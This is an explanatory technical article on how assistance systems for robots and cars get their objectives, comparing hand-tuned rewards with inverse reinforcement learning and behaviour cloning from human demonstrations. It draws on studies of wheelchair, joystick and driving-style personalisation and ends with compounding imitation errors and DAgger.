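# Learning the objectives of robot and driver assistance from human demonstrations

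## What assistance systems optimise, and why designers turn to demonstrations

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the same robot or vehicle at the same time. For example, a lane-keeping system turns the steering wheel slightly while the driver holds it, and a surgical robot stops the surgeon's instrument at the edge of a forbidden region. The machine in shared control is an assistance system, which acts alongside a person to help with that person's own task.

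An assistance system needs a standard for good outcomes. Engineers write that standard as an objective, a function that scores behaviour. They call it a reward when higher scores are better and a cost when lower scores are better. A designer can write the function by hand or have a program infer it from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task.

### A car and a robot arm

A simulated car and a joystick-controlled robot arm illustrate the problem. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) uses a very simple car model that crosses a flat map at a constant speed v. The driver chooses only the heading u, so the car's position changes at the rates v cos u and v sin u along the two axes. The driver has to get from the bottom of the map to the top without leaving the road. With the robot arm, a person might try to grasp a cup. They can bring the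 hand near the cup easily enough, but guiding it through the last few centimetres while watching through a camera is hard.

Write u_H for the person's input, u_A for the machine's, and u for the command that the car or arm finally carries out. In input mixing, the machine changes the person's command before anything moves. Blending is the form of input mixing that averages the two commands:

u = (1 − α) u_H + α u_A

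Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the machine's share of the command. If the driver steers toward 30 degrees, the machine computes 10 degrees and α is 0.25, the car heads at 25 degrees. When α can only be 0 or 1, the person and the machine take turns. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) tested this with a telepresence robot, which drove itself until its operator took over with the joystick, and found outcomes similar to those of a shared-control version. In haptic assistance, the machine pushes on the steering wheel or joystick. The person feels the push and may resist it, and the vehicle carries out whatever command the person ends up giving, so u = u_H.

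A handful of other terms recur in all of this work. The state, s, is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next; Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as a minimal set of variables that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes the system's future. For the simple car it is the position on the map. For the arm it includes the joint angles and the place of the cup. An action, a, is what the person or machine does in a state, and roboticists use "action", "input" and "control" for the same thing. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A feature, φ(s,a), is a measurable property of behaviour, such as distance from the lane centre. Most objectives in this field multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

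R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

The value function, V(s), is the expected total reward from following a policy from state s onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Just before a left turn, for example, driving straight on and beginning to steer earn the same immediate reward, since both keep the car on the road for now. But driving straight on has a lower value because it takes the car off the road two seconds later.

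### Help designed by hand

Some methods for choosing u_A have no explicit objective. In a force field, obstacles repel and goals attract, and the designer adds both effects to the person's command, so that u = u_H + u₋ + u₊ in Scobee's notation. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes a current version for a robot arm. Once the operator brings the hand within 40 centimetres of the object, the field draws the commanded position toward the grasp point, with a strength of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction repeats at every control cycle, so the approach tightens progressively, but the operator can pull away at any time. The designers chose both the distance and the strength, rather than deriving them from anything about the operator.

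Users notice when such numbers are wrong for them. In a study in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people drove a simulated robot by keyboard. They called the help from a potential-field baseline "too present" and "too aggressive", and the robot sometimes ignored their commands and reached the goal by routes they did not want. They were happier with the paper's own method, which helps little in open space and more strongly near an obstacle or a predicted goal. That method also sometimes overrode them, and it left 2.7 per cent of runs unfinished.

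Virtual fixtures restrict motion instead of adding to it. According to *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026), they are the dominant mechanism of shared control in surgical robotics. A guidance fixture acts like a rail, favouring the part of the operator's push that lies along a preferred direction. A forbidden-region fixture acts like a wall, blocking motion into a chosen region. Both work very well when the designer knows the path or boundary beforehand, but they help little when two goals conflict and the operator has to trade one off against the other.

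Designers handle trade-offs by writing a weighted cost function. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) uses one to assist a learner driving a simulated racing car. An optimiser computes the steering angle and acceleration that minimise the cost, which includes a potential field that penalises crossing the track boundary. The system controls the speed itself and applies torque to the learner's steering wheel. The torque depends on the computed angle and the current level of assistance.

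Force fields and costs are more alike than they look. A potential field is a cost whose downhill slope gives the force, and its strength setting is a weight, so both approaches require someone to choose numerical values.

### How hand-set weights go wrong

Specifying what a system should optimise is hard, even for people who do the task every day. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver balances on a highway: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well".

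Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well specialists had managed. They collected 19 publications that train self-driving policies by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and collecting reward. They picked ten for close study, corresponded with the researchers about missing details, and ran the rewards through eight sanity checks. Six of the checks produced definite findings:

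| Check | What the published rewards showed |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for driving habits instead of outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, 2 more arguably |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate an acceptable level of risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Does it contain loopholes that a learner can exploit? | No blatant ones; one racing car hugged the track centre because the reward paid for it |
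| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Did the publication specify the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

The remaining two checks are for missing features and for features that count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues treat both as warning signs but do not report counts for either.

A simple example shows how easily the crash result happens. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 2 points for a crash. Staying parked earns 0, while driving halfway and crashing earns 5 − 2 = 3, so a perfect optimiser of this reward would set out even if it were certain to crash halfway.

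Raising the charge fixes the ranking, and then the question becomes how much risk the reward accepts. Knox and colleagues look for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked score equally:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total score of a trip. With a charge of 15 points, a crash halfway scores −10 and a completed trip scores 10, so the two sides balance at p = 0.5. Half the trips end in a crash, which works out at one crash every 15 kilometres, and the reward still rates this as no worse than staying at home. In this toy reward the charge in points always equals the kilometres per crash that the reward will accept. Anyone who wants a million kilometres between crashes has to charge a million points. Among the published rewards, the most cautious would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That yardstick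 is rough, since Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, and one of the rewards came from a racing game that nobody should hold to road standards. A factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

Low collision penalties have a practical defence. A beginner crashes constantly, and if every crash is heavily penalised, its best policy is not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this problem with one of the hand-written rewards it uses for comparison, under which a learner penalised for collisions and rewarded for nothing settled at a speed near zero. Another reward, with weights of 10 for collisions, 1 for speed, 2 for lane-keeping and 0.5 for steering, got the car moving, but it often swung from side to side in its lane. A third, dominated by its safety penalty, produced comfortable but overly timid driving. Knox and colleagues answer that the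 defence confuses the objective of the task with the way the learner is trained. Designers could fix the true penalty first, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the policy improves. They proposed this method but left it to others to show that it works.

The finding about trial and error has the longest history. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) described engineers who tried one set of weights after another until the result looked good, and quoted two of them, Reynolds and Rynaski, as saying, "The real criterion of performance is judgment". If that is right, the objective was in the engineer's head, and the written function was just whatever made one particular optimiser produce behaviour the engineer liked. On a different road, or with a different training time, the same function may no longer produce behaviour the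 engineer likes.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation. Some newer work avoids committing to a single set of weights. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training draws many of the weights at random from ranges that the designers set, so the weights still reflect someone's opinion about driving. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and the penalty for a collision is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed and α is between 0 and 3. When α is 0, a car that crashes at a speed of 10 loses as much as it would gain by reaching the goal.

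Another approach, used in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), is to have a language model write the code for the reward terms. The model aims to maximise a separate fitness score, which the researchers define as the task success rate. The researchers therefore still choose the objective, but through the fitness score instead of the reward terms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects that such rewards still combine several terms into one number, which loses their order of priority.

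These rewards were all for self-driving cars, and not every failure carries over to assistance. In shared control the user decides whether to set out, so a reward that undervalues staying parked does less direct harm. But the ratio between the weights matters as much as it does in a self-driving car. It determines how far the machine will steer away from a parked van when doing so slows progress, and a designer has no better source for that ratio than the engineers in Knox's sample had.

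### What a demonstration replaces

People constantly make trade-offs that they cannot state, and a recording of their behaviour captures the result. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used such recordings to set up a robotic car. Their algorithm inferred the trade-offs between the costs in the car's path planner from a few demonstrated trajectories.

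Learning from demonstrations usually replaces only the designer's choice of trade-offs. As Knox and colleagues point out, these methods traditionally assume a weighted sum of features that the designer has already chosen, and learn only the weights. The resulting objective does not account for any feature the designer left out. Flexible functions such as neural networks can replace the list of features, but the learned reward is then hard to evaluate because there is no correct one to compare it with.

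The designer also supplies a model of the machine and a model of how people choose. The machine model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Without it, the program cannot work out what else the demonstrator could have done. The model of how people choose links the demonstrator's objective to the recorded actions.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the researchers chose the features and an algorithm inferred their weights from demonstrations. The simulated car travelled down a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could move to any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. There were 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible, and the algorithm looked for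 weights and a policy to match. The collision feature received a weight of −0.0767 for the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, and +0.2340 for the "nasty" style, which consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. In all five cases the learned policy resembled the demonstrated style, although the researchers picked that policy by inspection from those the algorithm had produced. Two minutes of driving replaced rounds of tuning, and this worked equally well when the driver was trying to crash.

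### Copying the driver or inferring the objective

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to use a recording. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions in each state without inferring their purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an objective that would explain the actions, then computes a policy from it. Abbeel and Ng argue for IRL on the grounds that traffic differs on every trip. A copied swerve does not help when the other cars are in different places, but an objective that penalises collisions still applies.

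They also tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards hidden in a few regions. A crude copier, which repeated the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the expert's performance. The comparison somewhat favoured IRL, because its program had been given a model of how moves worked on the grid and a list of which regions might matter. IRL needs far fewer demonstrations when such information is available and accurate, but errors in it carry over into what IRL learns, which makes copying look more attractive. An objective is also useful for assistance because it can score any action, including one that the user has just proposed and no demonstrator ever took.

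Kalman (1964) posed the question behind IRL before the term existed. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, he asked which objectives would make a given control law optimal, where a control law is a fixed rule that turns the state into a command. He answered this fully for a narrow class of problems, with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a quadratic cost, a single control variable and a fully measurable state. Control engineers still call this inverse optimal control.

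A year later, Obermayer and Muckler asked the same question about people. They took published mathematical models of human operators in tracking tasks, dropped the reaction delay because the method could not handle it, and computed the cost function that each operator would have been minimising. Some of the weights came out negative, which, taken literally, means that the operator welcomed error. They suggested more plausible explanations: the true objective might not be quadratic, or the operators might have responded to quantities that the models left out. They had too few subjects to tell. The negative weights were an early sign that the method returns an answer whether or not its assumptions hold.

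Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, restated the problem for reinforcement learning and found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has shaped the field since. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. They proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided part of this problem with an algorithm that finds a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, without guaranteeing that it recovers that reward.

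### The two assumptions

To get from a recording to an objective, most methods assume two things about the person in it.

One assumption is that the demonstrator had no help, meaning that u_A = 0 during the recording and the executed command u was the person's own. Scobee describes an "unassisted expert such that u = u_H". That equation is enough for input mixing, where any change the machine makes to the command makes u differ from u_H. It is too weak for haptic assistance, where u = u_H holds by design even while the machine is pushing on the wheel and influencing what the person does. The methods therefore need the stronger assumption of manual operation, in which the machine contributes nothing to the command or to the forces on the person's hands.

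The other assumption is that the demonstrator acted well by the light of the objective that the program is trying to find. In its strict form, the demonstrator was optimal: in every state, they took the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted value afterwards. Hardly anybody drives like that. The usual relaxation comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who were working with noisy records of real driving. Their demonstrator is noisily optimal, choosing better behaviour more often than worse. If ξ stands for a whole trajectory and R(ξ) for its total reward, then

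P(ξ) ∝ e^R(ξ)

A trajectory that scores 1 point less than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that scores 5 points less is about 150 times less likely. Under this model, demonstrators often make mistakes that lower the score slightly but rarely make ones that lower it a lot. The model doesn't account for a demonstrator who makes the same serious mistake every time.

Abbeel and Ng assume less about the expert, who need only be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. Their guarantee is correspondingly modest, since a policy that matches a poor demonstrator also performs poorly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, thinks even near-optimal demonstrations are rare when people operate robots, because remote operation is awkward, a robot may have many joints to manage at once, and people have limited attention.

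Both assumptions rule out other explanations for what the recording contains. Suppose a car drifts toward the kerb. The driver may not mind being near the kerb, may be tired, or may have learned that the car's active lane-keeping system will bring it back. The recordings can look identical in all three cases, and a program that makes both assumptions will infer from each that the driver doesn't much mind drifting.

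## Choosing whose behaviour to record

The designer has to decide whose behaviour to record before a program can infer an objective from it. There are four obvious candidates, and three of them are usually not the person who will later get the help. Choosing one of those three therefore adds an assumption about what the user wants, on top of the assumptions that the demonstrator operates manually and behaves near-optimally.

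| Demonstrator | What speaks for the choice | What the designer then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An expert doing the task alone | Few mistakes, and one recording can serve many users | The user wants the expert's trade-offs |
| The future user | The trade-offs come from the person who has to live with them | The user wants help that behaves as they do |
| A human helper in the act of helping | The recording shows when to step in and how hard | The user wants as much help as this helper gave |
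| A large group of ordinary drivers | Many situations, and no one person's quirks dominate | The user wants what most drivers do |

A recording of a helper also includes the person being helped, whose behaviour is not manual operation. A program can still learn from the recording if it models the helper and does not treat the other person's behaviour as unassisted driving.

### Matching the user to an expert

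Experts steer differently. One takes a bend close to the inside edge, another stays wide, and both finish quickly. A user who likes the wide line will probably dislike a joystick that keeps pulling toward the inside.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Customizing haptic and visual feedback for assistive human–robot interface*, kept four experts on file and gave each user the one who drove most like them. Their 23 users steered a simulated robot along a winding road on a screen, using a force-feedback joystick. Each user drove four curved stretches five times, and for each stretch the researchers kept the attempt with the median time, which discards lucky and unlucky runs alike. They then used inverse optimal control to fit a cost function to those attempts, summed over every time step:

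L = Σ (c_v v² + c_ω ω² + c_in d_in² + c_out d_out²)

Here v is the forward speed, ω the turning rate, and d_in and d_out the distances to the inner and outer edges of the road. The last two terms penalise distance from each edge. Moving closer to one edge takes the robot farther from the other, so the ratio of the two terms' weights sets its position. Without the speed and turning terms, equal weights would put the robot in the middle of a straight road 50 pixels wide, and making c_in 1.5 times c_out would put it 20 pixels from the inner edge.

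The fit assumes each attempt was locally optimal, meaning no small change would have lowered its cost. This assumption is doubtful for people who had practised for only five minutes and had never driven with force feedback before.

Three numbers then describe each driver: the ratio c_v/c_ω, the ratio c_in/c_out, and a measure of how the costs of moving compare with the costs of edge distance. The program adds up the raw differences between a user's three numbers and each expert's, and picks the expert with the smallest total. Because the differences aren't rescaled, the number that varies most between people has the most influence on the match.

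The system guides the user along the chosen expert's line. On a new road, it computes that line by minimising the expert's cost function. Slower users get more help. When the robot strays far from the line, the system removes up to 10 per cent of the user's sideways push if the user is as fast as the expert, and up to 90 per cent if the user is among the slowest. The user also feels the correction in the joystick, so the system combines input mixing with haptic assistance.

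In the test, users drove whole laps with no help, with this guidance, with an automatic zoom of the display, or with both. The researchers excluded one of the 23 users for being distracted. Guidance alone cut lap times by 9 per cent compared with no help. The zoom seemed to slow users down by about 10 per cent, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. When users had guidance alone, their laps were clearly faster with the customised version than with a generic one.

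The generic version guided everybody along the centre of the road at the 90 per cent setting. Customising therefore changed both the driving line and the strength of the guidance, and a quick user may have gained because the system interfered less. Nobody drove with a badly matched expert, a comparison needed to show whether the matching matters. The experiment provides good evidence for adjusting help to the person, but little about whose line to use.

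### Recording a helper at work

An expert who drives alone never has to decide whether to interfere with somebody else. Kucukyilmaz and Demiris (2018), in *Learning Shared Control by Demonstration for Personalized Wheelchair Assistance*, recorded a person who did. A user sat in a powered wheelchair with a force-feedback joystick, and a remote assistant held a second joystick while watching a camera picture and a map. Software joined the two sticks with virtual springs, and a third spring pulled the resulting command back toward zero. All three springs had the same stiffness, so with both sticks held still the command settles at

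u = (u_H + u_A) / 3

with u_H for the user and u_A for the helper. If the user pushes to 0.9 and the helper holds 0.3, the chair gets 0.4.

The experimenter served as the assistant, with instructions to help only when the driving looked dangerous, for example too fast or close to a collision. She helped each user through one lap of a figure-of-eight track. For half of the users, a program trained on that single lap then replaced her.

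The program used a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts an output by comparing the present situation with recorded ones. Its inputs were 16 laser distances to nearby obstacles, the chair's speed and turning rate, and the user's joystick command. Its output was the helper's joystick command. The inputs did not include the chair's position on the map, so the program could not just memorise where on the track to push. Two situations a and b have the similarity

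k(a,b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2l²)

where the length l sets how quickly similarity fades. The predicted command is

û_A = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where y lists the helper's recorded commands, k the similarity of the present situation to each recorded one, K the similarities among the recorded ones, and σ² the noise in the recording. With only one recorded moment, a push of 0.5, and almost no noise, the program pushes 0.5 in an identical situation, about 0.30 at a distance of l, and less than 0.01 at a distance of 3l. So in a strange place its output drops to zero. Zero is not neutral with these springs, because a helper's stick fixed at the centre turns a user's push of 0.9 into 0.3. The chair slows down when the program is lost, which is a sensible default in a corridor.

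This is behaviour cloning applied to the helper. The program outputs a command continuously and varies how hard it pushes, with no separate decision about whether to help. An earlier method by Soh and Demiris learned when to override the user altogether.

Kucukyilmaz and Demiris tested the program in two ways with 24 able-bodied people, 12 in each group. One group kept the human helper throughout, and the program tried to predict her commands on later laps. Its normalised error stayed below 0.06, both on the figure of eight and on a simpler rectangular track that it had never seen. The other group drove with the program itself. Compared with the people who had the human helper:

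- Their laps took longer.
- Their average distance from obstacles was not detectably different.
- Their own joystick movements were smoother, while the program's commands were much jerkier than the human's.
- The program pushed harder than the human had.

Questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload, comfort or enjoyment. Participants could not tell which kind of helper they had, and both groups tended to guess a robot.

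By copying the helper, the program learned to give similar help in similar places. But Kucukyilmaz and Demiris took human assistance as the ideal and included no laps without help, so the users might have done as well alone. With 12 people in a group, finding no difference in safety is also weak evidence that there was none.

The program's predictions depend heavily on how the helper behaved on the one recorded lap. With one user she gave little help during the demonstration and more on later laps, and the program continued to predict fairly weak help. It predicted strong help for another user, with whom she had been dominant during the demonstration. A second demonstration might have evened this out, but the method would still rest on the assumption that the right amount of help is the amount this helper chose to give. She decided how much to help by judging danger. A user who wants to go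 fast or to practise would judge differently, and the recording doesn't capture those aims.

### Recording the user

Recording the future user seems to avoid the problem of learning other people's preferences. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard did this in *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015). The user drives the car manually in the style they want, and IRL fits a cost function to that driving. The car then plans its own trajectories with the fitted cost function, so its driving matches the user's style, whether sporty or relaxed, without anyone tuning acceleration limits by hand. Kuderer et al. showed with data from real drivers that the method could reproduce different styles.

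Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, put limits on what the user's recording can change. Their motion planner keeps its own guarantees, including collision avoidance, and the learned style only affects which of the permitted plans it prefers. Four people drove a simulated car with a gaming steering wheel, for 15 minutes on an empty oval track and 15 minutes among seven slower cars. One of them had professional training as a test driver. From each person's driving, the method estimated a preferred gap to the car ahead:

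gap = d_min + t_s v

If d_min is 5 metres and t_s is 1 second, a driver doing 50 kilometres per hour wants a gap of about 19 metres. The estimate of d_min is the median of the smallest gaps the driver left. One accidental close call has little effect on the median, but if a driver regularly follows too closely through inattention, the car will treat this as a preference and follow too closely as well. The fitted parameters appeared to differ between the four drivers, as personalisation requires.

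All of this assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with 14 driving tasks, such as changing lanes around a slow car or turning at a junction. In a later session they rode as passengers through six of these tasks, which the researchers sorted into four groups. They experienced each task in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was their own. Defensiveness was scored from measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed in a turn.

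Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own on at least one task. Taken individually, only two of the four tasks showed a significant effect: overtaking a slow car while another approached fast in the next lane, and stopping at a red light before a left turn. On a gentler lane change, participants on average preferred a less defensive style than their own, because several had driven more defensively than any of the prepared styles and still did not choose their own. One of them complained about how much room the car was leaving, although they had left exactly the same amount themselves.

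On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of participants preferred the driving style that they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent identified their own style wrongly. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was their own (r = 0.86). The style they thought was their own correlated less strongly with their actual style (r = 0.40).

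A more accurate algorithm wouldn't solve this problem for a designer who wants to copy the user, because even a perfect one would reproduce the trade-offs behind the user's driving, and the user would find the car too aggressive. More recordings wouldn't help, since they would show the same driving. Asking users to demonstrate what they want may not work either, because Basu and colleagues point out that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they would like a car to drive them.

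The result warrants some caution. The sample was small and young, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the participants could only pick the best of four styles, so their ideal remains unknown. They were also passengers, whereas an assisted driver still steers, and a lane-keeping system that follows a different line from the driver's will keep pushing against them. People may well want a car to be cautious when it drives them but to follow their own line when it helps them steer, and the study only covers the first case.

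A reasonable compromise is to start from the user's own driving and learn a correction from another source. Basu and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of input to the demonstrations, which is the subject of Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*. The correction would have to depend on the situation, because the gap between actual and preferred driving varied widely between tasks.

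### Ordinary drivers and their habits

A large group of drivers will cover more situations than any one person can, but the groups in research have often been small. Basu and colleagues took many of their measurements of driving style from what they called the largest naturalistic study of lane changes, in which 16 commuters made 8,667 lane changes over 23,949 miles.

Pooling people averages out individual oddities, but leaves the habits that most of them share. Suppose that 7 out of 10 drivers roll through a certain stop sign without quite stopping. Under the noisily optimal model, odds of 7 to 3 imply that

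R(roll) − R(stop) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

and the program concludes that rolling is better. A machine that maximises this reward will then roll through every time, although three drivers in ten stopped. Adding a feature for breaking the law doesn't solve the problem, because the program would learn its weight from the same drivers. The designer would have to impose the law from outside as a fixed limit, much as Menner and colleagues do with collisions.

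In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into traffic violations that occurred while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, was engaged. The investigation covered an estimated 2.88 million vehicles (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025) and involved 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). The regulator's summary, reproduced on Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* page, mentions 18 complaints and one media report about red lights. Some allege that the car did not stop fully, which sounds like a human driving habit.

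None of these records attributes the behaviour to copied human driving. In a letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked instead whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them properly. A car that fails to detect a red light can run it even if no driver in its training data ever did.

Speeding is just as ambiguous. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Belgian road-safety group's finding that FSD averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones the group tested. People speed in such zones too, but FSD also displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of them, sometimes moments after correctly identifying the sign. An error in applying the limit would explain the speeding even if FSD had not learned it from human drivers. NHTSA is also reviewing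 a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), which rests on three videos and gives no cause for the speeding.

An investigator could separate the explanations by looking only at places where the car displayed the correct limit and checking whether it speeds most where human drivers do. This would require the training recordings, or at least speed data from the same roads. Until somebody does this, the worry that a car trained on recordings of the public will copy their habits remains sound in theory, but these cases are not evidence for it.

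### Performing and teaching

All the demonstrators so far have simply done the task, but a person who knows that a machine is watching might do better to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In ordinary IRL, the human acts as though the robot did not exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the human's best policy, even when the robot assumes the human will act that way.

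In one example, a human and a robot run a small office-supply business. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Before watching, it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

If θ = 0.49, staples are slightly better: two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each item is worth 1.00. A human who simply performs the task therefore makes two staples. The robot assumes the human is performing in this way and concludes that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25. At that average, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and the mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. At the true θ, they are worth 45.9, while the mixed batch would still be worth 50.

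If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, since a performer would make a mixed pair only if indifferent. The robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total. The human loses 0.02 by making the mixed pair but gains 4.1 from what the robot produces. The robot's estimate of θ is slightly wrong, but much closer to the true value than the 0.25 it would otherwise have used.

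The same sums show when teaching pays. Making staples earns the human 2(1 − θ) directly and 90(1 − θ) through the robot, while making one of each earns 1 + 50. The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51

or θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. Anywhere between these values, the human should make one of each. A performer would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried a larger problem, in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. A performer went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher also visited the second-best area, which earned less reward but gave the robot a better picture of the whole grid. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned better from the teacher than from the performer on all three measures. Teaching worked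 best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. If the robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from the demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best path.

The teacher in that experiment was an algorithm with an exact model of how the robot would interpret each move, which human demonstrators rarely have. A driving instructor might give a parked van an exaggerated amount of room to teach a learner, and a program that treats all demonstrations as performance would take the exaggeration as a real preference. Teaching also requires demonstrators to know their own objective, and Basu's participants could not pick out their own driving. The argument is strongest for an expert who has been told how the program learns, and hardly applies to commuters who have forgotten that they are being recorded.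 A designer should tell demonstrators whether to perform or to teach, record which instruction they got, and use a program designed for that kind of demonstration.

### What to keep in the recording

The instruction and what each side did are among the details that nobody can reconstruct later. In blending with α at 0.25, a driver at 30 degrees and a machine at 10 produce a heading of 25, but so do a driver at 20 and a machine at 40. These cases look the same in a log that contains only the final command, although the first driver was steering too far and the second not far enough. The recording therefore needs u_H and u_A as separate columns. With haptic assistance, where u = u_H by design, it also needs the force that each side applies. Kucukyilmaz and Demiris logged both joystick commands and both forces 20 times a second.

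The log should also show whether assistance was on at each moment, what kind it was and how strong it was. In the wheelchair study, users drove some laps with force feedback from the helper and some without, while the software combined the two commands in the same way throughout. Users applied significantly more force when the feedback was off. Someone who later analysed those forces without knowing the setting could mistake the difference for a change in how users wanted to drive. Treating assisted recordings as manual ones causes larger errors, and neither kind of error can be corrected if the log doesn't show when the machine was active.

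The record should also include the device, for a similar reason. In pilot runs for the study by Basu and colleagues, some participants recognised their own driving by its faults, which came from an over-sensitive steering wheel and an unresponsive brake. One remembered braking too early and stopping at a junction, and blamed the tight brake. An IRL program could not detect the brake's effect and would infer that the driver preferred to stop early. Basu and colleagues adjusted the brake and steering, and smoothed the recorded paths.

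Smoothing itself affects the inferred objective, so the raw data should be kept too. For one participant, smoothing reduced the variance of the car's position around the lane centre by 15 per cent. Suppose a program models the driver as noisily optimal with a cost of wx², where x is the car's position relative to the lane centre, so that P(x) ∝ e^(−wx²). The variance is then 1/(2w), so reducing it by 15 per cent makes the inferred weight w about 18 per cent larger. The larger weight would suggest that the driver cares more about staying near the lane centre, even though only the filtering changed.

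## Inferring an objective from the recordings

After preparing the recordings, the designer has to choose between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Cloning is simpler because it needs no list of features, model of the machine or theory of how people choose, and most robots that learn from people today use it. Much of what designers add to cloning is meant to address a well-known weakness in the method.

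### How copying errors grow

Recordings of a driver who stays in the lane don't show how to get back into it. Suppose a policy copied from these recordings steers slightly wrong and the car ends up half a metre to the left of anywhere the driver went. The policy has no example for this position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car moves further from anything in the recordings.

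Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a state that the expert visited, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost J then satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because a mistake can spoil the steps that follow it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy averages only 0.1 mistakes per run while it stays in states the expert visits. But if the first mistake spoils every later step, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 5. Doubling the length of the run raises that number to about 19.

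Their remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples. The current policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for every state the policy reaches, and the program retrains on the old and new examples together. The error rate ε is then measured on the states the policy visits. If an expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the bound becomes uTε, which grows in proportion to T. In the example above, with u = 3, the bound is 0.3.

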